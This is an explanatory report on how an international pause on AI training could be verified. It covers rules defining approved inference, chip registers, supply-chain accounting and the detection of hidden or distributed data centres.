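# Verifying That Data Centres Run Only Approved Inference During a Pause on AI Training

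## Training, inference and the proposal to pause only one of them

Inference-only verification is a proposed way to enforce an international pause on AI development. Data centres would keep running existing AI models that the parties to the agreement have approved, while an outside party checks that nobody uses the same chips to train new ones. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines the term as verifying that the monitored chips run only inference, and only on permitted models. No government has signed such an agreement, and the tools for checking compliance are not yet ready to deploy. The idea relies on the fact that training a model and running it place very different loads on a data centre.

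### How the two jobs load a data centre

A model like those behind chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers called weights and a program that combines the weights with an input to produce an output. Training is computation that changes the weights. Inference is running the finished model on inputs without changing its weights.

To train a model, the developer feeds it a batch of examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error. These results form the gradient, g. The developer then updates the weights using w_new = w_old − η·g, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A large run repeats this process with new batches many thousands of times, over weeks or months.

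Training a large model on one machine would take too long, so developers spread the work over many racks (cabinets of connected AI chips). In the simplest arrangement, each rack or group of racks holds its own copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training data, so each copy computes a slightly different gradient. The copies have to average their gradients before the next step, or they would become different models. A gradient has one entry per weight, so at two bytes per entry, each copy of a trillion-weight model has 2 terabytes to share at every step.

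Inference needs far less data transfer than this. A prompt arrives as text, the chips run it through the weights, and an answer goes out. An answer of a thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) is about 4 kilobytes, so the training step above moves roughly 500 million times as much data. These are round numbers for illustration, and pictures, video and long documents narrow the gap, but it stays very wide. A rack doing inference also needs little data from other racks, because it can hold a whole large model. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, has over 13 terabytes of fast memory, and the weights of a trillion-weight model take up 2 terabytes. Companies do often spread a busy model across several racks because it is more efficient, so keeping each copy inside one rack would lose some of that efficiency.

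Two networks serve a rack. The backend network links racks to each other at very high speed, and gradients travel over it. In a common type of server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, every chip has its own backend port, rated at 400 gigabits a second. The frontend network connects the rack to storage, to the rest of the data centre and eventually to users. Prompts and answers travel over it, and so do the weights when somebody loads a model. It is ordinary data-centre networking, with far less capacity per chip. (Inside the rack there is a further set of links, faster than either, which both jobs use constantly.)

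This separation accounts for much of the proposal's appeal to engineers, since in principle one can restrict the backend and monitor the frontend while customers notice little. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note on devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic on a cable, nacicankaya suggests an inference-only retrofit of existing hardware as the first demonstration to build.

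Traffic between racks is only a clue, though, because developers know ways to train with fewer exchanges, so low traffic doesn't by itself prove that nobody is training. Satellite photographs and electricity bills won't reliably separate training from inference either, since both use the same chips and much the same arithmetic (every training step begins with what amounts to inference). Verifiers therefore have to check more closely what the chips are computing.

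### Operators, verifiers and the trouble with promises

The operator owns or runs the data centre and has to show compliance. Technical papers usually call it the "prover". The verifier checks the operator's claims, and might be a rival state or an international body. In a deal between the United States and China, American verifiers would check Chinese operators and Chinese verifiers would check American ones.

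The standard explanation for why rivals would not just take each other's word is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to AI labs. Even if two rivals both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, each may get the outcome it likes best by training in secret while the other stops, and the one it likes least by stopping while the other trains in secret. A promise doesn't change these incentives, but a check that catches secret training early does, because the cheat gains little before the other side finds out and resumes. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 statement by the American AI company Anthropic on AI systems that build their successors, describes the same temptation, saying that whoever carries on while the others pause "could inherit the lead".

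In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask for warning signs that are early, meaning that other parties detect a violation before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and reliable, meaning that they are very likely to detect it at all. They also expect states to be much more likely to sign up to rules that they can check in this way. An honest operator should want good checks too, because it cannot show that it is honest without them, and at present it would struggle to do so. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that a company can announce a slowdown and go on improving its models internally, and that there is no common standard or independent body to catch it.

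A verifier who could see everything in a data centre would see the model's weights and the customers' prompts, which the operator needs to protect. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check and keep everything else private. Its first example is the claim that a given set of chips does inference and not training. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds equipment for such checks, so it has an interest in the answer. The claim is still a good starting point because it is so narrow that the verifier needn't judge whether a model is dangerous or a training method acceptable.

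### Why keep inference running

The simplest pause would switch the chips off, which is comparatively easy to check. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting the data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres turn back on. David disclaims any expertise, but the economic argument doesn't need much. A shutdown would take away every service that people and businesses already run on these models, along with the revenue that pays for the chips. If inference continues, users keep those services and operators keep selling them. Operators would still lose the next model and whatever they hoped to earn from it, which is a serious loss for a company built on releasing better models, but much smaller than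 losing everything. A pause that allows inference should be easier to sign, and probably easier to keep, since fewer people in each country would press for its end.

Allowing inference to continue also has drawbacks. An operator who decides to cheat already has a powered, staffed and connected data centre. AI companies also use inference on their existing models to do AI research. Anthropic says that as of May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. A pause on training leaves such work legal unless the parties forbid it separately. Lui supports work on inference-only checks but warns against committing most technical and political effort to them. Lui contrasts them with training verification, in which the verifier checks that training stays within agreed limits. Training verification would let some training continue, but is arguably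 harder to do.

### Where the proposal came from

Checking that chips do no training at all is a recent idea in a field that began with other questions. Amodo dates the field to spring 2020, a month before the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, when Miles Brundage and other researchers from OpenAI, Google Research, and several universities and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They wanted specialists in computer security, hardware and cryptography to make it possible for outsiders to check claims about AI, mostly those that companies make to users and regulators about safety, fairness and privacy.

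In 2023, Yonadav Shavit applied the idea to rules that states might set for large training runs, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind). The scheme has three parts: chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, developers keep enough records of each training run to show an inspector how those weights were produced, and somebody tracks the chip supply so that nobody can secretly gather enough chips for a large training run outside the system. Training would continue within limits, and inspectors would have to work out what kind of training had taken place. Under an inference-only rule, they would have the simpler task of checking whether any had taken place, but several elements of Shavit's scheme would still apply.

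The survey by Wasil and colleagues came a year later and covers ten methods for finding unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. Five need no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three need access to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two need special hardware that makes chips report their location or any forbidden use. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that no single method is foolproof and hope that the methods will cover each other's weaknesses.

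Most of these methods find buildings, chips and money. They reveal little about what a known data centre is computing, which a verifier must know to enforce an inference-only rule. Among the first five, energy monitoring comes closest, because electricity use gives a rough estimate of the amount of computation. According to the paper that lists these methods, such coarse measurements would probably catch only large violations, and even an on-site inspection would probably need chips with activity logs to detect an unauthorised training run. In the survey literature of 2025, a verifier has two tasks: confirming that declared chips do what the operator says, and confirming that there is no large stock of undeclared ones. Telling inference from training is part of the first task, and success there is worth much less if the second fails.

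The proposal reached a wider public with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* ("Plan A"), a scenario about how the world might avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. In their July 2026 launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress that they are recommending this course, not predicting it. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Countries declare their chips, and the world pauses all new training runs. Training resumes after long negotiations, under rules that open AI research to everyone's view. Lui reports that the plan puts inference-only verification first and verified training second.

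A month later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the same group, suggested a domestic version in *How to pace the US frontier*. The US government would order a temporary pause on improving the most capable models and enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on inference. They see this as a stopgap until there are measures that allow training to resume, and think the government could impose some such rule with essentially no further preparation. That may be true domestically, because a government can audit its own companies and prosecute those that lie to its auditors. Most of the technical difficulty of verification arises because a rival state can do neither.

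### The politics in 2026

In its statement of 4 June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development (work on the most capable models), and that it would expect to join a pause if other leading developers did so verifiably. Under its conditions, several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Anthropic acknowledged that training runs "are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that nuclear verification took decades to build.

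The Fudan analysis describes a cool reception to the statement. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before it and released two new models five days after. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused the company of seeking government intervention to protect its own position. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the report a "bait and switch" because its evidence concerned programming tools under human oversight rather than systems that improve themselves. These objections concern Anthropic's motives and forecast, not whether anyone could verify a pause. The Fudan analysts doubt that too, partly because so many companies, universities and open-source groups now develop AI.

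On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatories and stressed that they were asking for preparation, and not yet for a change in the pace of development. By mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made their own commitments on a slowdown, which prompted the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans said that AI was developing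 too fast and 8% that it was moving too slowly.

Governments have done less. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke afterwards of agreement on "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by researchers from both countries (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), goes further. It argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two governments can cooperate, and it also examines the limits of such cooperation. The American companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). This domestic arrangement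 is the closest they have come to accepting outside checks.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 6 December post that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that they should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China" (quoted in International Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026). He put the chances of such a pause at "very low" and was especially doubtful that it would last, but added that "we should try". He thinks a looser slowdown is more realistic. It would combine strong regulation in democracies, export controls on chips and tighter security at AI companies to hold China back, some restraint by China for its own political reasons, and a few negotiated measures such as incident hotlines. Hardly any of this would require one country to inspect what another's data centres are computing.

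Trump has rejected calls for a pause, arguing that restrictions would give China an edge, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Asked about Amodei's post on 8 December, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework based on broad consensus. In the remarks the newspaper quotes, she neither accepted nor rejected the idea of a pause.

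## Writing the rule: which workloads count as approved inference

Inspectors can't verify compliance with a rule worded only as "inference only", because the programs, files and network traffic they can look at have no reliable label for what a computation is for. The agreement needs a rule that inspectors can check from records and that an operator can't satisfy while training a model.

Earlier proposals mostly allowed some training and capped its size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes data centres that keep a register of what their chips did, so that a verifier can confirm that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large training run. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bans training runs above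 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years for the higher one.

An inference-only pause caps training at zero, so someone has to define exactly what counts as training. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a model's total training computation, or the share of chip time spent on training, gives little information about compliance with finer rules, and calls for evidence that identifies each workload.

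The draft treaty legally defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters (its weights and similar numbers) "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". The definition names fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning (a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked). A separate clause on development methods excludes those that don't change the parameters, such as prompting. The definition is sensible, but an inspector still has to work out from the evidence whether anything was being optimised.

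### Three candidate rules

The simplest rule is that no weights may change. To check it, an auditor would take a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights when the operator loads them and compare it with one taken later. The auditor would also need to know what else was in the machine's memory, because the operator could be changing a second copy.

A rule that only forbids changing a model's weights allows too much, since an operator could still bring in and run a model trained elsewhere. Read literally, the rule also misses most of the work of training, because nearly all the computation in a training step goes into finding the gradient and very little into the update itself. The rule therefore has to cover computing gradients for an update as well as applying them. Forbidding all weight changes also rules out some harmless work. Operators often round weights to fewer digits to reduce the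 cost of running a model, and this changes most of the weights.

A stricter rule permits only the programs and weights on an approved list. The auditor needs a fingerprint of each listed item, a record of inputs and outputs, and a way to re-run a sample of the inputs to check that the listed program gives the recorded outputs. Nobody has to decide whether an unfamiliar computation is training, because anything that doesn't match a listed program is a violation.

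*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) compares an allowlist, which permits only what is listed, with a blocklist, which bans named models and permits the rest. Scher leans towards an allowlist because it is hard to establish what a model cannot do. A blocklist would also miss newly trained models. The closest precedent Scher finds is digital rights management, the cryptographic locks on films and software, which has a poor record. However, those locks have to work on devices in customers' homes, whereas inspectors can guard a data centre. The main drawback of an allowlist is that legitimate users must wait for approval before they can run a university's home-made model or a weather simulation. An allowlist also doesn't restrict what people use an approved model for.

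*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a rule that doesn't depend on identifying the program. A workload is compartmentalized if it splits into separate pieces, each with small inputs, small outputs and little computation. The paper argues that inference is naturally compartmentalized and that frontier training can't be.

A training step needs far more input data than an inference request. A request containing a million tokens of text is about 4 megabytes. A training step for a trillion-weight model has to start from the current state of the training run. In a common set-up, this takes 2 bytes per weight for the weights and 8 more for running averages that the training method keeps. The total is about 10 terabytes, or about 2.5 million times the size of the request. The auditor would measure what enters and leaves each piece and limit the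 computation in between. This suits an operator that wants to keep its code secret.

The paper's claim is about frontier training, but smaller experiments could still matter. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* raises the possibility that developers would keep making progress by training thousands of small models, one to a rack. According to research by Barnett that Scher cites, around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Compartment limits might allow such experiments, depending on how tight the limits are. They would also forbid some legitimate inference with large inputs.

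### Why the program's text is not enough

Instead of measuring workloads, the verifier could ask for the operator's code and read it. This often works, because a reviewer who finds standard training routines can tell that the code trains a model, but it can't work for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Whether a program does training is such a property if training is defined as turning old weights and data into better weights.

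No procedure can detect training in every program. If one could, it could also tell us whether any program Q ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs Q and trains a model only if Q finishes, then check whether the new program trains a model. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell whether every program finishes.

The theorem is about arbitrary programs with unlimited time and memory. Inspectors may still be able to assess a particular program, but no scanner can be right about every program an operator might submit. Practical obstacles probably matter as much. Operators can write code that is hard to read, and reviewers would have to recognise unpublished training methods.

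A program's behaviour also depends on its input. An interpreter carries out whatever instructions it receives, so it will train a model if somebody sends it training code. Many AI agents include an interpreter because they write and run code. An approved agent would have to run its interpreter without access to the AI chips.

One practical rule would permit only programs that operators submit in a format that allows only known operations, in a fixed order, with a limit on the number of steps. Every such program finishes, and a reviewer can trace where each number comes from. Inference suits this format fairly well, since a model repeats much the same sequence of operations for every token it produces.

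The other answer is for reviewers to reject whatever they can't clear, and to accept that some of it will be harmless. The amount of extra work this creates depends on when the review happens. If a classifier screens a million live workloads a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, inspectors face 1,000 false alarms every day. If reviewers instead examine 200 programs before any of them runs, and wrongly hold up one in twenty, ten developers have to explain or rewrite their code. These figures are invented, but they show why it is better to make the difficult judgements once, when a program joins the list.

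### Hard cases

Read literally, the three rules give these answers:

| Workload | No weights change | Approved list | Compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts or synthetic data from an approved model | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Fine-tuning for a customer | Forbids, if add-on weights count | Forbids | Forbids large jobs, may allow small ones |
| Text notes kept between sessions | Allows | Allows, if the note-keeping program is listed | Allows while the notes stay short |
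| Testing a model that has no approval yet | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| Gradients for safety research | Allows | Forbids, unless the program is listed | May allow small jobs |
| Video and computer use | Allows | Allows | Forbids much of it |
| AI research by an approved model | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Rollouts, a model's recorded attempts at tasks, are the hardest case. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* points out that most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating and scoring rollouts, which is inference. A list of approved models helps when the rollouts come from the model being trained, because that model keeps changing and its outputs stop matching any listed weights. But no check on the computation can distinguish an approved model's rollouts from its answers to customers. The same is true of synthetic data, which one model writes for another to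 learn from.

An agreement can only regulate what happens to such outputs afterwards. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-generated data developers may train on, which models may produce it, or which subjects it may cover. A verifier would have to see the later training to enforce these limits, so how much stockpiled rollouts undermine a pause depends heavily on how much compute is undeclared.

Fine-tuning a model for a customer is training, even if the customer is a hospital that wants the model to use the hospital's terminology. A popular method that takes less compute leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter, so the rule should count adapters as weights. The parties could allow some fine-tuning as a controlled exception. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that each update step ran on the declared data and weights,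 and treats adapters as the natural place to start. Such a proof would show that the operator did what it declared, but not that the resulting model is harmless. In a strict pause, customers would probably have to rely on instructions and examples in the prompt.

An assistant that keeps notes about its users and rereads them later also learns in the everyday sense, though its weights stay fixed. The rule could reasonably allow such notes if they are readable text, because the verifier can treat them as one more input, record them and limit their size. A block of numbers tuned to improve the answers does the same job as weights, so the rule should treat it as weights. Models also hold temporary numbers computed from the conversation so far. These are harmless if the rule relies on a list of approved programs, since the verifier can regenerate them from the text with the listed program.

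Evaluating an approved model is ordinary inference, but a candidate for the approved list has to run before it is approved. Scher also expects thorough testing to include fine-tuning, to bring out abilities that a model doesn't show by default. Some safety research needs gradients too, for example to trace which parts of a model contributed to an answer, with no intention of updating the model. The draft treaty lets its technical body grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Under an inference-only pause, such work probably belongs in a small separate facility with its own inspectors and a fixed allowance of chip time, because otherwise the rule for every data centre would need an exception for gradients.

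Video is difficult to accommodate because the files are so large. An hour of video at 5 megabits a second is 2.25 gigabytes, more than 500 times the size of the million-token request above. Models that operate a computer by looking at its screen can also receive images all day. Data limits designed for text would block this work, but raising them enough to allow video would also let through other large files. If a listed program generated the outputs, the verifier can check them by re-running it, but it can't regenerate the inputs because they come from outside. The parties could confine video work to designated racks with stricter checks, or require the operator to shrink the images before they reach the racks.

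None of the three rules restricts what a conversation is about, so all of them allow a listed model to be used to invent a better training method. Scher considers keeping models that can do AI research off the list. Developers could filter out or remove the relevant knowledge, train the model to refuse, or test that it can't do the work, but Scher finds that all of these have significant robustness problems.

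Classifiers could instead scan every prompt and answer for forbidden research. AI companies already scan for other kinds of misuse, so Scher thinks adding a category would be fairly easy. Proving to an outside inspector that the classifier scanned everything would be much harder, and users might disguise their work. Scher and colleagues focused their 2025 draft on training but warned that once models could automate much of AI development, an agreement would also have to control inference, by more invasive means.

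### Who approves, and what happens to old models and new code

The draft treaty leaves routine decisions to a technical body, with a veto for the United States and China. That body keeps a list of permitted training techniques, and an inference-only agreement could use the same arrangement for models and programs. A veto makes it hard to slip a dangerous model onto the list. It also lets a government block a rival's product for commercial reasons, so the parties would need to agree on criteria in advance. Cankaya suggests a standard set of evaluations, which the parties could update, applied to the model together with its scaffold (the software that gives it tools and instructions). The rule covers systems that a company uses only internally, which is important because a company can do AI research with a model it never sells.

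Somebody also has to review inference code, which contains trade secrets. Scher proposes AI reviewers that report only breaches of the agreement. Inspectors would then need assurance that these reviewers see all the code and can't be tricked.

At first, the list would contain only models trained before the pause. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 whose training had exceeded their limit. Many had openly released weights, so the draft lets people keep using them but bans training them further with more than 10^23 operations. An inference-only rule would ban all further training on monitored chips.

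The parties could set a cut-off date by which each operator submits a commitment (a short fingerprint that identifies the weights without revealing them) for every model it wants to keep using. Any later change to the weights would produce a different fingerprint. Versions of a model with rounded weights would need their own commitments, and a half-trained model would have to stay as it was on the cut-off date. If the parties announced the date well ahead, companies would have a reason to finish as much training as possible before it.

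Software updates are a more frequent problem. A reader commenting on the forum version of Cankaya's paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, warns that any version change can silently stop a re-run from exactly matching the original run. Operators must then either freeze all their software or keep revalidating it, and freezing it is a bad idea when a newly discovered security hole needs patching.

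The draft treaty has an emergency procedure that the parties could adapt for patches. The head of the technical body can change certain limits at once if waiting would be a security risk, and the change lapses after thirty days unless the two governments approve it. Emergency approval is more dangerous for patches, because it would let in code that reviewers had barely read. Requiring both sides to sign the patch first would help. Cankaya, writing about the machines that audit the records, thinks that even very simple, secure hardware could check for the two signatures. The same design keeps old records available so that verifiers can screen them again with better software, which might reveal a bad patch months after it was approved.

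### Wording that companies cannot easily stretch

One prediction in forum discussions of these proposals is that companies will widen the meaning of "inference" to include what is now called training. The example given is reasoning models, which improve their answers by writing out long chains of intermediate steps, so some progress now comes from inference rather than more training. The prediction is plausible because researchers have already experimented with models that adjust their own weights while working on an answer, and a company could sell that as a product feature.

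A definition that relies on what the operator calls a workload would not survive this for long. It would be safer to define approved inference by conditions that an inspector can check, and to forbid everything else until somebody approves it. Combining the three candidate rules gives a definition along these lines:

- The computation uses only programs and weights on the approved list.
- It does not compute gradients for an update, or search in any other way for better weights, adapters or tuned numbers.
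- The verifier can reproduce its outputs from the recorded inputs, within an agreed margin of error.
- It leaves behind nothing that affects later outputs, except readable text that the operator records and counts as an input next time.
- Each job stays within fixed limits on input, output and computation.

The rule relies mainly on the approved list. The size limits are a backup in case reviewers approve a program that can train, and the condition on what a job leaves behind covers products that learn from their users by adjusting hidden numbers.

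Learning through stored text remains permitted, because no wording cleanly distinguishes a system that learns this way from an assistant with extensive memory. The parties can only limit how much text a system may keep. They would also have to revise the definition as methods change. Under the draft treaty's voting rules, a company that wanted a looser definition would need the approval of both the US and Chinese governments.

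## Counting the chips and securing the site

The rule applies only to chips that the verifier knows about. An operator with a second set of chips in an unmarked building could train there while its declared data centre passed every test. It could even use the declared chips to help with the training, by generating rollouts at the large declared site and updating the weights at a small hidden one.

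Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the verifier's job into three parts: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention goes to the first part. They expect the third part to fail first as violations require less computing power, because it is the only part where the verifier has to look for something that may not exist.

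### Declaring and tagging the hardware

Each state would first list its data centres, the owner of each site, and the type, serial number and rack of every AI chip. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. It also requires chips to be moved into monitored facilities, so inspectors would have fewer places to visit.

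Inspectors would then count the chips, compare serial numbers with the list, and attach tags that nobody can remove without visible damage. On each visit, they could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). Chips that report their own location might reduce the number of visits. These checks catch an operator that moves chips it has declared, but they don't find chips it never declared.

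Chips differ in speed, so the parties also need a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which can mislead. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese buyers probably bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips before sales stopped in April 2025. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, yet the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference. A stock of H20s would therefore be more useful for generating rollouts than its H100-equivalent total suggests, so the register should also record each chip's model.

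### Checking the declarations against production and sales

To find undeclared chips, the verifier needs a total that doesn't depend on the declarations, and the obvious source is the factories that make the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for monitoring hardware because frontier AI needs so much of it and because large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

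Very few companies can make the hardware. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe the supply chain, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. With their records, the verifier can do a simple sum:

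missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in transit or storage − chips destroyed

Any error in the other terms causes an error in the answer. For example, an operator could write off working chips as broken, so inspectors should watch the destruction of broken chips.

New chips are easier to account for than existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's scenario, describes the project's method, in which the United States and China tell chip companies to supply only licensed customers and both send auditors to the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking would be technically sufficient today. The parties could stop production if it failed, and a secret factory for frontier chips is not currently feasible because it would be too large and complex. If no new chips can avoid tracking, the search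 for hidden ones has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. However, Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis does not cover how the two countries would check each other's enforcement. This omission matters most for chips that China designs and makes itself, since no foreign supplier has sales records for them.

Existing chips have been sold through ordinary commerce for years. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from public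 sources, covers sites with only 15% of the chips.

Even legal sales are hard to count from outside. ChinaTalk estimates China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from one older chip, Nvidia's A100. Inspectors with access to the sellers' books should get a much more accurate count.

Inventory records may be false when chips have been smuggled. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that allegedly has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. Counting the chips on site and comparing the total with import records would reveal such a gap. Epoch AI estimates the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and from evidence of resale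 inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates can be checked against each other.

### Looking for undeclared sites

The verifier can also search for the buildings. The table combines the thresholds in *How to Catch a GPU* with Scher and Thiergart's power figure for the largest size, and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | What is visible outside | Prospects for finding it |
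|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Very large cooling plant and power supply | Good |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Mostly good |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container | Very poor |

Cooling equipment is the best clue that a building is a data centre. The machines in a 10,000-chip site fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Joshua Clymer's data-centre classifier, which detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip detection limit depends on this single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find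 smaller sites.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal how many chips are inside. Epoch AI's researchers estimate a data centre's power from the number and size of the cooling fans in satellite images. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the true cooling capacity can be double or half the estimate. Images are still useful for checking what companies declare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both.

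Electricity records offer a second clue, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Verifiers also need the utility to cooperate, and a state might keep the power use out of the utility's records by generating electricity off the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that some naval reactors produce roughly as much electricity as a 100,000-chip site uses.

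A government could try to hide a site under the sea, underground or in an ordinary industrial building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a 100,000-chip site under the sea is technically possible, but that the hands-on maintenance which large training runs need would be extremely difficult there. Underground sites are easier to maintain, and industrial buildings are easier than either to set up unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although sites near the upper end would be hard to hide.

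A hidden site still needs suppliers and staff, so the remaining checks track people and purchases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Intelligence work doesn't need the other state's agreement. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power unilaterally.

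### Which chips can stay off the register

Registering every phone and laptop would be hopeless and is probably unnecessary. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites a Plan A estimate that training one frontier model on such devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Even a government able to enlist that many devices could hardly do so in secret. The largest successful decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

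Older AI chips are harder to leave out. According to the Institute for Progress, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and predates its current Blackwell chips. Developers have kept older generations in use for frontier training for roughly four years, so an agreement signed now would have to cover Hopper chips.

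The remaining exclusion is for small groups of AI chips. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s would spare universities and small companies the paperwork, and 16 chips on their own are far too slow to train a frontier model. But this exclusion is safe only if a large training run needs its chips in one place. In distributed training, many small groups of chips in different places work on the same run by exchanging updates over the internet.

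*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines this gap. MIRI's governance team wrote the draft treaty, which already banned linking small groups of chips for training. But an evader who kept every group below the threshold could, if inspectors found one, deny that it was connected to the others. MIRI built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger distributed runs. It then added a second threshold, under which any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s, must also be registered. Limiting memory makes sense because a group of chips has to hold the model, or its share of it, during training.

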